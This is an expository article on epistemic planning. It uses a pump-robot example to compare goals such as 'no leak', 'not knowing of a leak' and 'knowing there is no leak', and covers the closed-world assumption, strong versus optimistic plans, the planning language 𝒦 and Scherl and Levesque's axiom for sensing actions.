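# Planning to know that an outcome was avoided: knowledge goals and sensing actions

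## Actions, situations and what a planner knows

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with working out what an agent should do to reach a goal. A planner is a program that takes a description of the current situation, a list of available actions and a goal, and searches for actions that will achieve the goal. The designers of early planners assumed that the program would have all the relevant facts. Planning is different when some facts are missing, and different again when the agent has a *knowledge goal*, which is a goal about what the agent itself knows. For example, someone leaving on holiday wants the stove to be off and usually also wants to know that it is off, which is why people go back to look.

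*A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, 2017) defines the standard planning task as an initial state, a set of actions, a set of goal states and a function γ, where γ(s, a) is the state that results from taking action a in state s. A plan is a finite sequence of actions, and it solves the task if applying γ step by step from the initial state ends in a goal state. In Bolander's example, a father needs his daughter's present to be at home and wrapped. His plan is to go to the post office, pick up the parcel, go home and wrap it.

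Nobody writes out such a function state by state. If the father had n parcels to fetch, each either at the post office or at home, there would be at least 2ⁿ states, although the length of the shortest plan would grow only in proportion to n. Planning languages therefore describe each action by a *precondition*, which must hold before the agent can act, and an *effect*, which holds afterwards. The precondition of wrapping is that the father holds an unwrapped present, and its effect is that the present is wrapped. The classic language of this kind is STRIPS, which Fikes and Nilsson published in 1971.

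### The pump

One small example will serve throughout. A robot must run a pump and avoid a leak. The pump's seal may be cracked, and the robot does not know whether it is. The floor is dry at the start, and the robot knows that. Three facts can change:

- *Cracked*: the seal is cracked.
- *Leak*: leaked water is lying on the floor.
- *Pumped*: the robot has run the pump.

The robot has five actions. To keep things simple, it can perform any of them at any time.

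| Action | Effect on the world | What the robot senses |
|---|---|---|
| pump | Pumped becomes true; Leak becomes true if the seal is cracked | nothing |
| checkSeal | none | whether Cracked is true |
| checkFloor | none | whether Leak is true |
| mop | Leak becomes false | nothing |
| replaceSeal | Cracked becomes false | nothing |

The action *pump* covers one complete run, and water escapes only during a run. The robot does not notice a leak unless it checks the floor. checkSeal and checkFloor are *sensing actions*, which let the agent learn whether a condition holds without changing anything else.

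For all the robot knows at the start, it may be in either of two worlds. Running the pump does different things to them.

| | Before pump | After pump |
|---|---|---|
| Sound world | seal sound, floor dry | seal sound, floor dry, pump run |
| Cracked world | seal cracked, floor dry | seal cracked, floor wet, pump run |

### Fluents, situations and what an action changes

The *situation calculus* is a logical language for reasoning about change. John McCarthy introduced it in 1963, and Ray Reiter later gave it the form that most researchers now use. *Knowledge Equivalence in Combined Action Theories* (Petrick and Levesque, 2002) sets out that form compactly. A *fluent* is a fact about the world that actions can change, such as Cracked, Leak or Pumped. A *situation* is the sequence of actions performed since the start. The constant S₀ stands for the initial situation, and do(a, s) stands for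 the situation that results from performing action a in situation s. If the robot pumps and then mops, the resulting situation is do(mop, do(pump, S₀)). Each fluent takes a situation as an argument, so Leak(s) means there is water on the floor in situation s.

A situation is a history rather than a snapshot, and this matters for a robot ordered to avoid something. Suppose the seal really is cracked. The robot can replace it and then pump, or it can pump, mop up the water and replace the seal afterwards. Both courses end with a sound seal, a dry floor and the pumping done, so every fluent has the same value in both. The two situations are still distinct because their histories differ, and only the second history contains a leak.

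To predict what holds after an action, a planner also needs to know what the action does not change. Dropping an object does not change its colour, and a naive formalisation has to include that fact along with every other non-effect. This is the *frame problem*. Brachman and Levesque (2005) put the number of such facts at about 2 × A × F for A actions and F fluents. Even the toy pump, with five actions and three fluents, would need about thirty.

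Reiter's answer was to write one *successor state axiom* for each fluent F, in this form:

F(x, do(a, s)) ≡ γ⁺(x, a, s) ∨ (F(x, s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(x, a, s))

Here x stands for whatever objects the fluent is about. The formula γ⁺ lists all the ways in which an action can make F true, and γ⁻ lists all the ways in which an action can make it false. (These two have nothing to do with Bolander's function γ apart from the letter.) In words: F is true after the action exactly when the action made it true, or when it was true already and the action did not make it false. The pump needs three such axioms:

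- Leak(do(a, s)) ≡ (a = pump ∧ Cracked(s)) ∨ (Leak(s) ∧ a ≠ mop)
- Cracked(do(a, s)) ≡ Cracked(s) ∧ a ≠ replaceSeal
- Pumped(do(a, s)) ≡ a = pump ∨ Pumped(s)

Because the checking actions do not appear, they are guaranteed not to change any of the three fluents, and their non-effects need not be stated separately.

Substituting *pump* for a and S₀ for s in the axiom for Leak gives Leak(do(pump, S₀)) ≡ Cracked(S₀) ∨ Leak(S₀). The floor is dry at the start, so Leak(S₀) is false. There is therefore water on the floor after pumping exactly when the seal was cracked beforehand.

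That conclusion is reliable only if the designer has listed everything that can wet the floor, as the axiom's "exactly when" requires. If a pipe overhead can also drip, the robot may reason correctly from the axiom and still reach a false conclusion.

### Knowledge as truth in every accessible situation

Nothing so far distinguishes what is true from what the agent knows. The usual way to do this goes back to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 logic of knowledge, which Moore (1980) applied to planning in *Reasoning About Knowledge and Action*. The agent knows P if P is true in every world compatible with everything the agent knows. If John knows P but does not know whether Q, then P is true in every world compatible with his knowledge, while Q is true in some and false in others.

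Moore considered a seemingly simpler approach, keeping a separate database of the sentences each person knows, and found that it soon fails. To record "John knows P, or John knows Q", one cannot put "P or Q" into John's database, because he could know that "P or Q" is true without knowing which. One needs two alternative databases, and adding "John knows R, or he knows S, or he knows T" raises the number to six. Ignorance is even harder to record. Leaving P out of John's database means only that whoever keeps the database cannot tell whether John knows P, and putting in "not P" would mean that John knows P to be false. The pump robot presents both problems. It does not know now whether the seal is cracked, and after checkSeal it will either know that the seal is cracked or know that it is sound, but the planner cannot tell in advance which.

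In the situation calculus, situations take the place of worlds. The relation K(s′, s) holds when an agent in situation s could, for all it knows, be in situation s′; then s′ is *accessible* from s. Knowledge is truth in all accessible situations:

Knows(φ, s) ≝ ∀s′. K(s′, s) ⊃ φ[s′]

The notation φ[s′] means the formula φ evaluated in s′. As Levesque and Lakemeyer (2007) point out in *Cognitive Robotics*, there must now be initial situations besides S₀, each the root of its own tree of possible futures. The pump example has two, one with a sound seal and one with a cracked seal. S₀ is whichever of them is actual, and both are accessible from it.

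By this definition, the robot initially knows that there is no leak (K¬Leak), because Leak is false in both initial situations. Cracked is true in one and false in the other, so the robot does not know whether the seal is cracked. After pumping without checking anything, it does not know that there is a leak (¬KLeak) or that there is none (¬K¬Leak). An order to "avoid a leak" can require either that the robot not know of a leak or that it know there is none, and pumping without checking satisfies only the first requirement.

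In this model, whatever an agent knows is true, because the actual situation is always among the accessible ones. The agent also knows every logical consequence of what it knows, which no real agent does. Moore accepted this second feature only as a plausible rule, one to withdraw in a particular case if there is better evidence that the person has not drawn the conclusion. He also held that knowledge is more than true belief. A gambler who is certain that his number will come up does not know that it will, even if he turns out to be right. Similarly, if the pump robot pumps on a correct hunch that the seal is sound, it still does not know that the seal is sound, because the situation with the cracked seal remains accessible.

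The joint study of knowledge and action began in 1969, when McCarthy and Patrick Hayes noticed that a person may be physically able to dial the combination of a safe and still be unable to open it because they don't know the combination. Moore (1977), in the conference paper *Reasoning About Knowledge and Action*, combined the possible-worlds logic of knowledge with a logic of actions. He developed the theory in his 1979 doctoral thesis, which he revised as a 1980 report with the same title as the conference paper, and again in Moore (1985), *A Formal Theory Of Knowledge and Action*. There he asks what an agent must know in order to act and how acting changes what it knows. Scherl and Levesque (1993), in *The Frame Problem and Knowledge-Producing Actions*, adapted Moore's account to the situation calculus and extended Reiter's solution of the frame problem to knowledge. They gave a longer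 treatment in a journal article, Scherl and Levesque (2003), *Knowledge, action, and the frame problem*. Meanwhile, other researchers were building planners that could sense. Petrick and Levesque list systems by Peot and Smith (1992), Pryor and Collins (1996), Etzioni and colleagues (1997), Weld and colleagues (1998) and Bacchus and Petrick (1998). These systems relied on variants of STRIPS or on special-purpose treatments of knowledge, and Petrick and Levesque complain that it is often hard to see how they relate to any general logical theory.

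### Belief states and three kinds of planning

Planners usually work with belief states, which are simpler than accessible situations. A *belief state* is the set of world states that the agent considers possible at one moment. Bolander counts a formula as true in a belief state when it is true in every member, which is the same as the definition of knowledge but without the histories. The pump robot's initial belief state has two members, the sound world and the cracked world. To find the belief state after an ordinary action, the planner applies the action to each member separately, so after *pump* there are still two members, one with a dry floor and one with a wet floor.

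An agent's belief state, the set of states it thinks the world may be in, may not include the real state. Son and Baral (2001), in *Formalizing sensing actions*, therefore pair the real state with the belief state, and call the pair *grounded* when the belief state includes the real state. The number of possible pairs grows quickly with the number of fluents. Three fluents give 8 world states, 256 sets of world states and 2,048 pairs.

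The kind of plan an agent needs depends on how much it knows at the start and whether it can sense the world while acting. *Classical planning* assumes a single known initial state and produces a sequence of actions. *Conformant planning* also produces a fixed sequence without sensing, but the sequence must reach the goal from every initial state the agent considers possible. *Contingent planning* produces plans that branch on the results of sensing actions.

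A conformant plan is sometimes easy to find. In another version of Bolander's story, there are two post offices, and the father does not know which has the parcel. He can try to pick it up at one, try again at the other, and then go home and wrap it. Before he sets out, he can work out that he will have the present after the second attempt, wherever it was. The robot also has a conformant plan for the pump, which is to perform replaceSeal and then pump. This prevents the leak in the cracked world and wastes a seal in the sound world. The contingent alternative is to perform checkSeal, replace the seal only if it is cracked, and then pump.

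Some problems have no conformant solution. Son and Baral describe a security door that the agent wants to open without knowing whether it is locked. Pushing the door while it is locked jams it for good. Flipping the lock unlocks a locked door but locks an unlocked one. Pushing right away therefore fails if the door was locked, and flipping the lock once before pushing fails if it was unlocked. Further flips only undo earlier ones, so no fixed sequence of actions works in both cases.

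The plan "If the door is unlocked, push it; otherwise flip the lock and push" covers both cases, but an agent that does not know whether the door is locked must check the lock before it can tell which branch to take. A contingent plan, whatever its goal, therefore requires the agent to know the answer to each test by the time it reaches that test.

### The closed-world assumption

Classical planners avoid all this by assuming that any fact not listed is false. Passengers read a railway timetable the same way, concluding from the lack of an entry for 3 a.m. that there is no train at 3 a.m. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, named this rule the *closed-world assumption*: if there is no proof of an atomic fact, take the fact to be false. Under the *open-world assumption*, only what one can prove counts as an answer, so a missing entry leaves open whether the fact is true or false.

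*Negation as failure* is the corresponding way of computing. To establish "not φ", the program tries to derive φ and concludes "not φ" if it fails. The programming language Prolog works this way. Levesque and Lakemeyer explain that this is attractive because it turns questions about the initial situation into something close to database look-ups. For instance, the program can find out whether "φ or ψ" holds by testing φ and ψ separately. This shortcut fails in an open world. The pump robot, for example, knows that the seal is either cracked or sound, but doesn't know which.

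The drawback, in their analysis, is that the assumption amounts to complete knowledge of the initial situation, with every question answered yes or no. They call this a very strong assumption for a robot, which one would expect to start with gaps in its knowledge and fill them by sensing. The assumption can also produce contradictions. Suppose a machine has two seals, and the record states only that at least one is cracked. The program can derive neither "seal 1 is cracked" nor "seal 2 is cracked", so it takes both to be false, which contradicts the record.

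The closed-world assumption suits a timetable because somebody took care to make the timetable complete, but nobody did the same for the robot's record of the pump. STRIPS nevertheless builds the assumption into its initial state, which lists only atomic facts, and Moore observed in 1980 that planners of the time often treated whatever they could not infer as false.

Such a planner starts the pump problem with an empty list, which has no entry for Cracked, Leak or Pumped. It therefore assumes that the seal is sound and never considers the world in which the seal is cracked. For the goal "Pumped and not Leak" it returns a one-step plan, *pump*. After the robot carries out the plan, the list has one entry, Pumped. If somebody asks whether there is a leak, the program answers no because it cannot derive one, and it would give the same answer even if there were a leak.

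## What "avoid X" can mean as a goal, and when ignorance satisfies it

In the pump problem, the closed-world planner answered that there was no leak, and it would have given the same answer if the floor had been flooded. Whether this is a failure depends on what "avoid a leak" meant as a goal. It could mean that there must be no leak (¬Leak), that the robot must not know of a leak (¬KLeak), or that the robot must know there is no leak (K¬Leak). A related goal, KwLeak, is to know whether there is a leak.

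Let s be the situation in which the plan ends. The table gives each goal's condition and shows whether the one-step plan *pump* achieves the goal.

| Goal | Condition | After *pump*, seal sound | After *pump*, seal cracked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¬Leak | Leak is false in s | yes | no |
| ¬KLeak | Leak is false in at least one situation accessible from s | yes | yes |
| K¬Leak | Leak is false in every situation accessible from s | no | no |
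| KwLeak | Leak has the same value in every situation accessible from s | no | no |

After pumping, one accessible situation has a dry floor and the other a wet one, whatever the seal is really like, so the last three rows have the same answer in both columns. More generally, Lang and Zanuttini (2013) point out in *Knowledge-Based Programs as Plans* that the truth of a formula built entirely from statements about knowledge depends only on the set of states the agent considers possible. The robot can therefore always work out whether it has achieved ¬KLeak, K¬Leak or KwLeak, but not always whether it has achieved ¬Leak. For the same reason, the plans in *Action representation and partially observable planning using epistemic logic*, by Herzig, Lang and Marquis, branch only on what the agent knows.

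The first three goals form a chain:

K¬X ⇒ ¬X ⇒ ¬KX

K¬X implies ¬X, and ¬X implies ¬KX, because the actual situation is always accessible. If X is false in every accessible situation, it is false in the actual one. If X is false in the actual situation, it is false in at least one accessible situation, so the agent cannot know X. Neither implication can be reversed. Pumping with a sound seal gives ¬Leak without K¬Leak, and pumping with a cracked seal gives ¬KLeak without ¬Leak.

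KwX is not really an avoidance goal, because KX satisfies it just as K¬X does. A robot that pumps, checks the floor and finds water has achieved KwLeak even though there is a leak. Adding either ¬X or ¬KX to KwX rules this case out and makes the goal equivalent to K¬X.

### When the record stands in for the world

A closed-world planner cannot distinguish these goals because it works with a single state. In a belief state with one member, "false in every member" and "false in at least one member" are equivalent. ¬Leak, ¬KLeak and K¬Leak therefore all become the same test: whether Leak is missing from the list. KwLeak is automatically true. The plan *pump* passes because nothing on the list or in the planner's calculation ever adds Leak to the list.

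The missing entry establishes only that the program has no derivation of a leak, which is much closer to ¬KLeak than to ¬Leak.

Classical planning still normally uses the closed-world assumption. PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, keeps it, and *PDDL Axioms Are Equivalent to Least Fixed Point Logic (Extended Version)* (2025) describes PDDL as the dominant language for specifying classical planning tasks. Planners built for incomplete information treat a missing entry differently. *Omnipotence Without Omniscience* (Golden, Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes a planner that explicitly records false facts as false. It treats an unrecorded fact as unknown unless it has separate grounds for concluding that its information on the matter is complete.

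The facts alone don't determine which reading is right. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026), a benchmark of logical reasoning for AI models, gives the model the same facts, rule and query several times, changing only the statement of which kinds of fact are complete. In its worked example, the correct answer is "unknown" under the open-world assumption but would be "false" under the closed-world assumption.

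A related inference is harmless. Herzig and colleagues note that one can usually conclude "I do not know φ" from a failure to prove "I know φ", which they call a kind of epistemic closed-world assumption. It is safer because it concerns the agent's own knowledge, and a designer can describe everything the pump robot knows without knowing anything about the seal. The robot can therefore conclude "I do not know that there is a leak" from an empty record, but it should not go on to conclude "there is no leak".

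### A goal that gives the agent a reason not to look

Suppose now that the planner does represent ignorance properly, and that its goal is "Pumped and ¬KLeak". ¬KLeak is true before the robot acts, since the robot starts out knowing that the floor is dry. It is still true after *pump*, and the robot only has to avoid finding out about a leak to keep it true.

Sensing can't help with this goal, and it can do harm. In the model of Lang and Zanuttini, all that a sensing action does is remove from the belief state every state that disagrees with the result. If X is true in every state of a set, it is true in every state of any smaller set taken from it. So an agent that knows X before sensing still knows X afterwards, and sensing alone can never turn KX into ¬KX. The reverse change is easy: the agent is unsure about X, looks, and finds that X is true. (The next section sets out how sensing changes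 knowledge in the situation calculus.)

Consider what this does to the robot's choice of plan.

- *pump* achieves the goal in both worlds.
- *pump*, then *checkFloor*, fails in the cracked world, because the robot sees the water.
- *checkSeal*, then *pump*, also fails in the cracked world. The robot knows that the seal is cracked and can predict the leak.

A planner that accepts only guaranteed plans must reject the second and third plans, even if checking uses no resources. Adding a repair, such as mopping up whatever the check finds, would make them acceptable, but *pump* alone is shorter and already sufficient. With K¬Leak as the goal, the planner has a reason to check, because *pump* alone fails in both worlds. A check can supply the missing knowledge and can never remove knowledge that the robot already has.

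An agent that has already discovered X can also return to ¬KX without removing X. Suppose the robot knows of a leak and opens a drain, which will empty the floor unless the drain is blocked. If the robot doesn't know whether the drain is blocked, the floor is now dry in one accessible situation and wet in another. ¬KLeak is therefore true again, whether or not any water has drained, and the robot's goal is satisfied as long as it doesn't look.

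¬KX is therefore a strange goal. Lang and Zanuttini ask "why should a robot care about not knowing something?" and answer that it may have an audience. Someone whose laptop is connected to a projector may avoid opening a folder because everyone in the room would see its contents. If other people see whatever the agent sees, the agent keeps a secret from them by not learning it. *Solving Gossip Problems using Answer Set Programming* (2020) includes goals that require some agents, who pass secrets to one another, to end up knowing certain secrets and not others. Maris, Sumic and colleagues (2023), in the conference tutorial *Introduction à la planification*, remark that a planning problem becomes adversarial once its goals include ignorance. So ¬KX is a reasonable way to formalise "keep X secret", but it is close to the opposite of what most people would mean by "avoid X".

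### A guaranteed plan for ¬X already delivers K¬X

A planner that has to guarantee success cannot achieve plain ¬X just by not looking, so this goal is not nearly as bad. Loose accounts of knowledge goals sometimes give the opposite impression.

A *strong plan* reaches the goal in every case the agent considers possible. The claim is that when the agent finishes a strong plan for ¬X, it knows that X is false.

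1. Let t be the actual situation at the end of the plan, and let t′ be any situation accessible from t.
2. The agent remembers what it has done and what its sensors have told it. So t′ must be the result of the same actions, with the same sensing results, starting from some initial situation s′ that the agent considered possible.
3. The plan branches only on sensing results. Starting from s′, it would therefore have prescribed these same actions, which makes t′ the end of a complete run of the plan.
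4. The plan is strong, so X is false at the end of every such run. X is false in t′.
5. Since t′ could have been any accessible situation, X is false in all of them, which is K¬X.

The converse is immediate, because K¬X entails ¬X. Strong plans for ¬X and strong plans for K¬X are exactly the same plans.

Yu, Li and Wang (2016), in *A Dynamic Epistemic Framework for Conformant Planning*, prove a formal version for plans without sensing. They write [a]φ for "φ holds after action a, however a turns out", and their key axiom is perfect recall:

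K[a]φ → [a]Kφ

If the agent knows beforehand that action a will bring about φ, then it knows φ after doing a. Applying this to each action in turn shows that if the agent knows at the start that its plan will bring about φ, it will know φ at the end.

In their example, a spy in a hotel has to reach a hiding place but isn't sure which of two neighbouring spots he is standing on. If he moves right, he is either in a hiding place or one step short of it, so even if he is safe, he doesn't know it. If he moves right and then up, he ends in a hiding place from either starting point and knows it without having looked at anything, so only this two-step plan is strong.

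In the pump example, a strong planner with the plain goal "Pumped and ¬Leak" has to reject *pump*, since that plan fails in the cracked world. It can replace the seal and then pump, or check the seal and replace it if necessary. Either way, the robot ends up knowing that the floor is dry, even though the goal doesn't include K. The same reasoning supports a translation that Maris and colleagues use, in which the goal of knowing whether a suspect is a terrorist becomes a goal about the world: the agent has declared him a terrorist and he is one, or has declared that he isn't and he isn't. The agent has to find out which is true because it must be right in every possible case, and a guess could be wrong.

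The proof depends on three assumptions.

The knowledge at the end of a plan belongs to the agent that holds the model and follows the plan. If an engineer works out the plan and a robot only executes the commands, the engineer may know that the floor is dry while the robot does not.

**The model must be correct.** The actual initial situation must be among those the agent considers possible, and the axioms must cover every way X can happen. If the axiom for Leak omits the dripping pipe overhead, a plan is strong only relative to the model. Writing K¬Leak as the goal would not help, because the robot would compute K¬Leak from the same model.

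Step 2 of the proof depends on perfect recall. Suppose the robot replaces the seal, pumps, and then loses its memory. The floor is dry, but the robot can't rule out that it pumped with the old seal. Step 2 fails because some accessible situations no longer belong to any run of the plan. Some logics deliberately leave recall out. In *Together We Know How to Achieve* (2017), an agent knows only what its present state allows it to distinguish, so it can choose an action that leads to one particular state and then be unable to tell that state from another. *Strategically knowing how* (2017) instead adopts the axiom that an agent who knows how to achieve φ also knows how to achieve knowing φ. The paper defends the axiom for agents that never forget, and observes that discussions of planning usually assume perfect recall without mentioning it.

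This is probably why many planners can leave K out of their goals. Herzig and colleagues include it because they require the agent both to reach the goal and to know that it has. For a strong plan under these assumptions, the second requirement adds nothing to the first.

### Where ignorance gets back in

Ignorance can therefore satisfy plain ¬X only if one of these assumptions is dropped. One familiar possibility is to adopt the closed-world assumption, which treats any fact absent from the record as false. The plan may still have to succeed in every case the planner considers, but the planner then considers only the case in which every unrecorded fact is false.

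A record can also mislead by what it contains. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair at an uncrewed lunar base where the inventory lists a spare power module that turns out to be unserviceable. The controller keeps the inventory separate from the robot's knowledge, in which every fact is true, false or undecided. Only trusted initial facts, sensing and physical evidence of an action's effects can decide a fact. The inventory only gives the planner hypotheses. A run can succeed only when the robot's knowledge, not its inventory, satisfies the goal. Otherwise, the robot must stop in a certified hold.

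Ignorance can also satisfy the goal if a plan needs to succeed in only some of the possible cases. *Tractable Epistemic Reasoning with Functional Fluents, Static Causal Laws and Postdiction* (2014) distinguishes strong goals from *weak goals*, for which a plan that possibly succeeds is enough. For the weak goal ¬Leak, *pump* is a good plan because the seal may be sound. Yu and colleagues show how a small formal error can cause a similar problem. Their formula for the existence of a conformant plan requires a sequence of actions after which Kφ holds. Without the K, the formula can be true even when no conformant plan exists, because a sequence that happens to work from the actual starting point is then enough.

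Some systems routinely act on such plans. FF-Replan, for instance, acts on unverified assumptions and replans when they prove wrong. Huang and colleagues compared this rule with their own controller, which acts on assumptions only if it can undo the action and otherwise verifies every precondition. Across 21,000 simulated trials with sound observations, the FF-Replan rule executed a hazardous action in 7% of trials and their controller in none. The comparison concerns the preconditions of dangerous actions, not goals, but both depend on whether the agent knows that a condition holds or only that it may hold.

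The remaining possibility is that someone other than the agent judges success. If an inspector finds the floor dry after the run, the robot has achieved ¬Leak, even if it pumped blindly. The same can happen in a formal theory. *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (2025) defines two tasks for a background theory Σ and an action sequence δ. The first requires Σ to entail that φ is true after δ, and the second requires Σ to entail that the agent knows φ after δ. Suppose Σ includes the fact that the seal is sound, but the robot doesn't know this. Then *pump* solves the first task for ¬Leak but not the second, because whoever wrote Σ can conclude that pumping won't cause a leak and the robot can't.

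A tester who inspects only the floor cannot tell whether the robot made sure of the outcome or was lucky, unless the tester also tries the robot with a cracked seal.

### The language K: two negations and two kinds of plan

Eiter, Faber and colleagues (2001), in *A Logic Programming Approach to Knowledge-State Planning*, designed a planning language, 𝒦, in which the user has to choose explicitly between these readings. The name refers to the changes in states of knowledge that the language describes, not to the operator K in K¬X. A state is a consistent set of literals, where a literal is a fluent or its negation. For a fluent f, a state may contain f, -f, or neither, and a state may be empty.

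The language therefore has two kinds of negation. *Strong negation*, written `-f`, is true when the state contains `-f`. *Default negation*, written `not f`, is true when the state does not contain `f`, and is the language's version of negation as failure.

| | state contains `leak` | state contains `-leak` | state contains neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| `not leak` | false | true | true |
| `-leak` | false | true | false |

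The two differ only in the last column, where the agent has no information. Goals can use either. `not leak` roughly corresponds to ¬KLeak and `-leak` to K¬Leak, provided the rules add a literal to a state only when there is good reason to.

The language also has two standards for plans. An *optimistic plan* achieves the goal along at least one possible course of events from at least one permitted initial state. A *secure plan* achieves it along every course of events from every permitted initial state, without reaching a point where the next action is impossible. Secure plans are the same as conformant plans.

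Eiter and colleagues illustrate all this with an old puzzle, the bomb in the toilet. There are p suspicious packages, exactly one of which contains a bomb, and dunking a package in the toilet disarms whatever is inside. The goal is `not unsafe`. In their first version, the statement `total armed(P)` makes the planner consider both possibilities for each package. Combined with the condition that there is exactly one bomb, this leaves p initial states. The rule for danger is:

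`caused unsafe if armed(P).`

Dunking a single package is an optimistic plan, since the bomb may be in that one. A secure plan has to dunk all p.

Their second version has one initial state, which contains nothing about any package, and a different rule:

`caused unsafe if not -armed(P).`

Now the situation is unsafe unless the planner has established that each package is not armed. The goal still uses default negation, but the rule behind it requires knowledge, so the plan must again dunk every package. With the old rule, the initial state in this version would contain no armed package, so nothing would make the situation unsafe and doing nothing would be a secure plan.

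The same choice arises for the preconditions of actions. In one variant, dunking a package may clog the toilet, and a clogged toilet can't be used for dunking. The precondition `not clogged` would be true after every dunking because the planner wouldn't know whether the toilet was clogged. Eiter and colleagues replace it with `-clogged`, which forces the plan to flush before the next dunking.

The pump fits into the language easily. Here is a version that considers both kinds of seal:

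```
fluents:   cracked. leak. pumped.
actions:   pump. replaceSeal. mop.
always:    executable pump.
           executable replaceSeal.
           executable mop.
           caused pumped after pump.
           caused leak after pump, cracked.
           caused -cracked after replaceSeal.
           caused -leak after mop.
           inertial cracked.  inertial -cracked.
           inertial leak.     inertial -leak.
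           inertial pumped.
           noConcurrency.
initially: total cracked.
           -leak.
goal:      pumped, -leak ? (1)
```

The number after the goal is the length of the plan, and `inertial` means that a literal stays true unless something makes it false. *pump* leaves the floor dry from the initial state with the sound seal but causes a leak from the other initial state, so it is an optimistic plan but not a secure one. The choice of negation makes no difference here, because every state contains either `leak` or `-leak`. With two steps allowed, *replaceSeal* followed by *pump* is secure.

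Without `total cracked.`, the single initial state contains nothing about the seal. The rule for a leak needs `cracked` in the state, so no leak follows, and the inertia rule carries `-leak` over from the initial state. *pump* is therefore secure for the goal `-leak`, although the robot doesn't know whether the floor is dry. The goal's strong negation doesn't protect the user, because ignorance now enters through the inertia rule instead of the goal. That rule is itself a default, under which the floor stays dry unless the planner can derive that it gets wet.

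Eiter and colleagues meet the same difficulty with the clogged toilet and solve it by suspending inertia after the risky action, which they call *conditional inertia*. For the pump, this means replacing `inertial -leak.` with two rules:

```
inertial -leak after not pump.
caused -leak after pump, -leak, -cracked.
```

Pumping now preserves the knowledge that the floor is dry only if the planner has also established that the seal is sound. The status of the one-step plan *pump* depends on the version:

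| Version of the program | goal `not leak` | goal `-leak` |
|---|---|---|
| with `total cracked` | optimistic only | optimistic only |
| without it, ordinary inertia | secure | secure |
| without it, conditional inertia | secure | not a plan |

The choice between the two negations matters only in the bottom row, where it determines the result. Eiter and colleagues acknowledge that a plan is secure only relative to the program's default assumptions, which may be wrong. They suggest finding a plan first and then testing it again with `total` statements added for the relevant fluents. In the middle row, adding `total cracked.` restores the initial state in which the seal is cracked, so *pump* is no longer secure.

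## How sensing changes knowledge in the situation calculus

In the language 𝒦, the designer had to rewrite the inertia rule for the dry floor so that the robot would no longer know the floor was dry after pumping with a doubtful seal. Each risky action needs a similar change. The situation calculus handles all of them with one axiom, which Scherl and Levesque wrote for the accessibility relation K. Together with the axioms for the ordinary fluents, it determines what the robot knows after any sequence of actions.

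Son and Baral explain that Moore treated accessibility as a fluent, which actions can change just as they change Leak or Cracked. This allowed Scherl and Levesque to give the accessibility fluent K its own successor state axiom.

### The axiom for K

Son and Baral set the axiom out in two formulas. The first is for an ordinary action a, which senses nothing:

K(s″, do(a, s)) ≡ ∃s′. K(s′, s) ∧ s″ = do(a, s′)

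The second is for an action sense_f, which senses the fluent f:

K(s″, do(sense_f, s)) ≡ ∃s′. K(s′, s) ∧ s″ = do(sense_f, s′) ∧ (f(s′) ≡ f(s))

Here s is the actual situation before the action, s′ is a situation the robot considered possible at that time, and s″ is a situation it considers possible afterwards. The formulas have three parts:

- K(s′, s): every situation the robot considers possible afterwards grows out of one it considered possible before.
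- s″ = do(a, s′): the same action took place in s′. The robot may be unsure what the world is like, but it knows what it has just done.
- f(s′) ≡ f(s): the sensed fluent has the same value in s′ as in the actual situation. If the values differ, s′ has no accessible successor.

An ordinary action therefore carries every accessible situation forward, while a sensing action carries forward only those in which f has the same value as in the actual situation.

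Levesque and Lakemeyer combine the two formulas using a predicate SF, for "sensed fluent". SF(a, s) is true when performing action a in situation s would return the answer yes.

K(s″, do(a, s)) ≡ ∃s′. K(s′, s) ∧ (SF(a, s) ≡ SF(a, s′)) ∧ s″ = do(a, s′)

The designer then has to define SF for each action. For the pump, the definitions are:

- SF(checkSeal, s) ≡ Cracked(s)
- SF(checkFloor, s) ≡ Leak(s)
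- SF(pump, s), SF(mop, s) and SF(replaceSeal, s) are always true

The last three actions return the same answer everywhere, so the answer carries no information and no situation drops out.

Suppose the seal really is cracked, and the robot pumps, then checks the floor. The table shows what happens to the two situations that were accessible at the start.

| | Sound seal at the start | Cracked seal at the start |
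|---|---|---|
| Start | accessible, floor dry | accessible, floor dry |
| After pump | accessible, floor dry | accessible, floor wet |
| After checkFloor | no longer accessible | accessible, floor wet |

The robot now knows that there is a leak and that the seal is cracked, although it has never looked at the seal. If the seal had been sound, the check would have eliminated the other column.

Sensing can also return a value instead of a yes or no. *Forgetting in Action* (Rajaratnam, Levesque and colleagues, 2014) describes a robot that downloads the key combination for a locked door. After the download, only situations with the same combination as the actual situation are accessible, so the robot knows the combination.

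### What follows from the axiom

Checking the floor does not wet or dry it. The sensing actions do not appear in the axioms for the ordinary fluents, so they can change only K. According to Son and Baral, this is one of the main results that Scherl and Levesque proved.

Knowledge also persists unless something relevant changes. Suppose the robot knows φ and performs an action a that doesn't affect φ. Every situation accessible afterwards has the form do(a, s′), where s′ was accessible before. Since φ was true in s′ and a doesn't affect it, φ is also true in do(a, s′). This solves the frame problem for knowledge, because nobody has to list what the robot still knows after each action. Ignorance persists in a similar way. If φ was false in some accessible situation, it is still false in the corresponding situation after an ordinary action that doesn't affect φ, so the robot can't learn about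 the seal by mopping.

Agents know the effects of their actions because the axioms for ordinary fluents apply in every accessible situation as well as the actual one. After *replaceSeal*, Cracked is false in all accessible situations, so the robot knows that the seal is sound without inspecting it. After *pump*, the robot can infer from the axioms only that the floor is wet if the seal was cracked.

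Finally, if an agent's knowledge is true before an action, it is also true afterward. Suppose the actual situation s is accessible from itself. Taking s as the s′ of the axiom gives do(a, s), which results from the same action and agrees with itself about the sensed condition, so the new actual situation is also accessible from itself. Levesque and Lakemeyer point out that a designer needs to stipulate such properties only for the initial situations, since the axiom preserves them. Rajaratnam and colleagues also require K to be transitive and Euclidean, where Euclidean means that any two situations accessible from a third are accessible from each other. These conditions ensure that an agent knows whether it knows something.

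In *AOL*, Lakemeyer and Levesque give an example of a robot that gains, keeps and loses knowledge. The robot is 6 units from a wall but has no information about the distance. Its sonar reports whether the wall is close, meaning less than 10 units away.

1. Before using the sonar, the robot doesn't know whether the wall is close, because a distance of 10 is possible for all it knows.
2. The sonar returns yes. Only distances below 10 remain possible, so the robot knows that the wall is close.
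3. If it now moves one unit towards the wall, every possible distance shrinks by one and the robot still knows that the wall is close.
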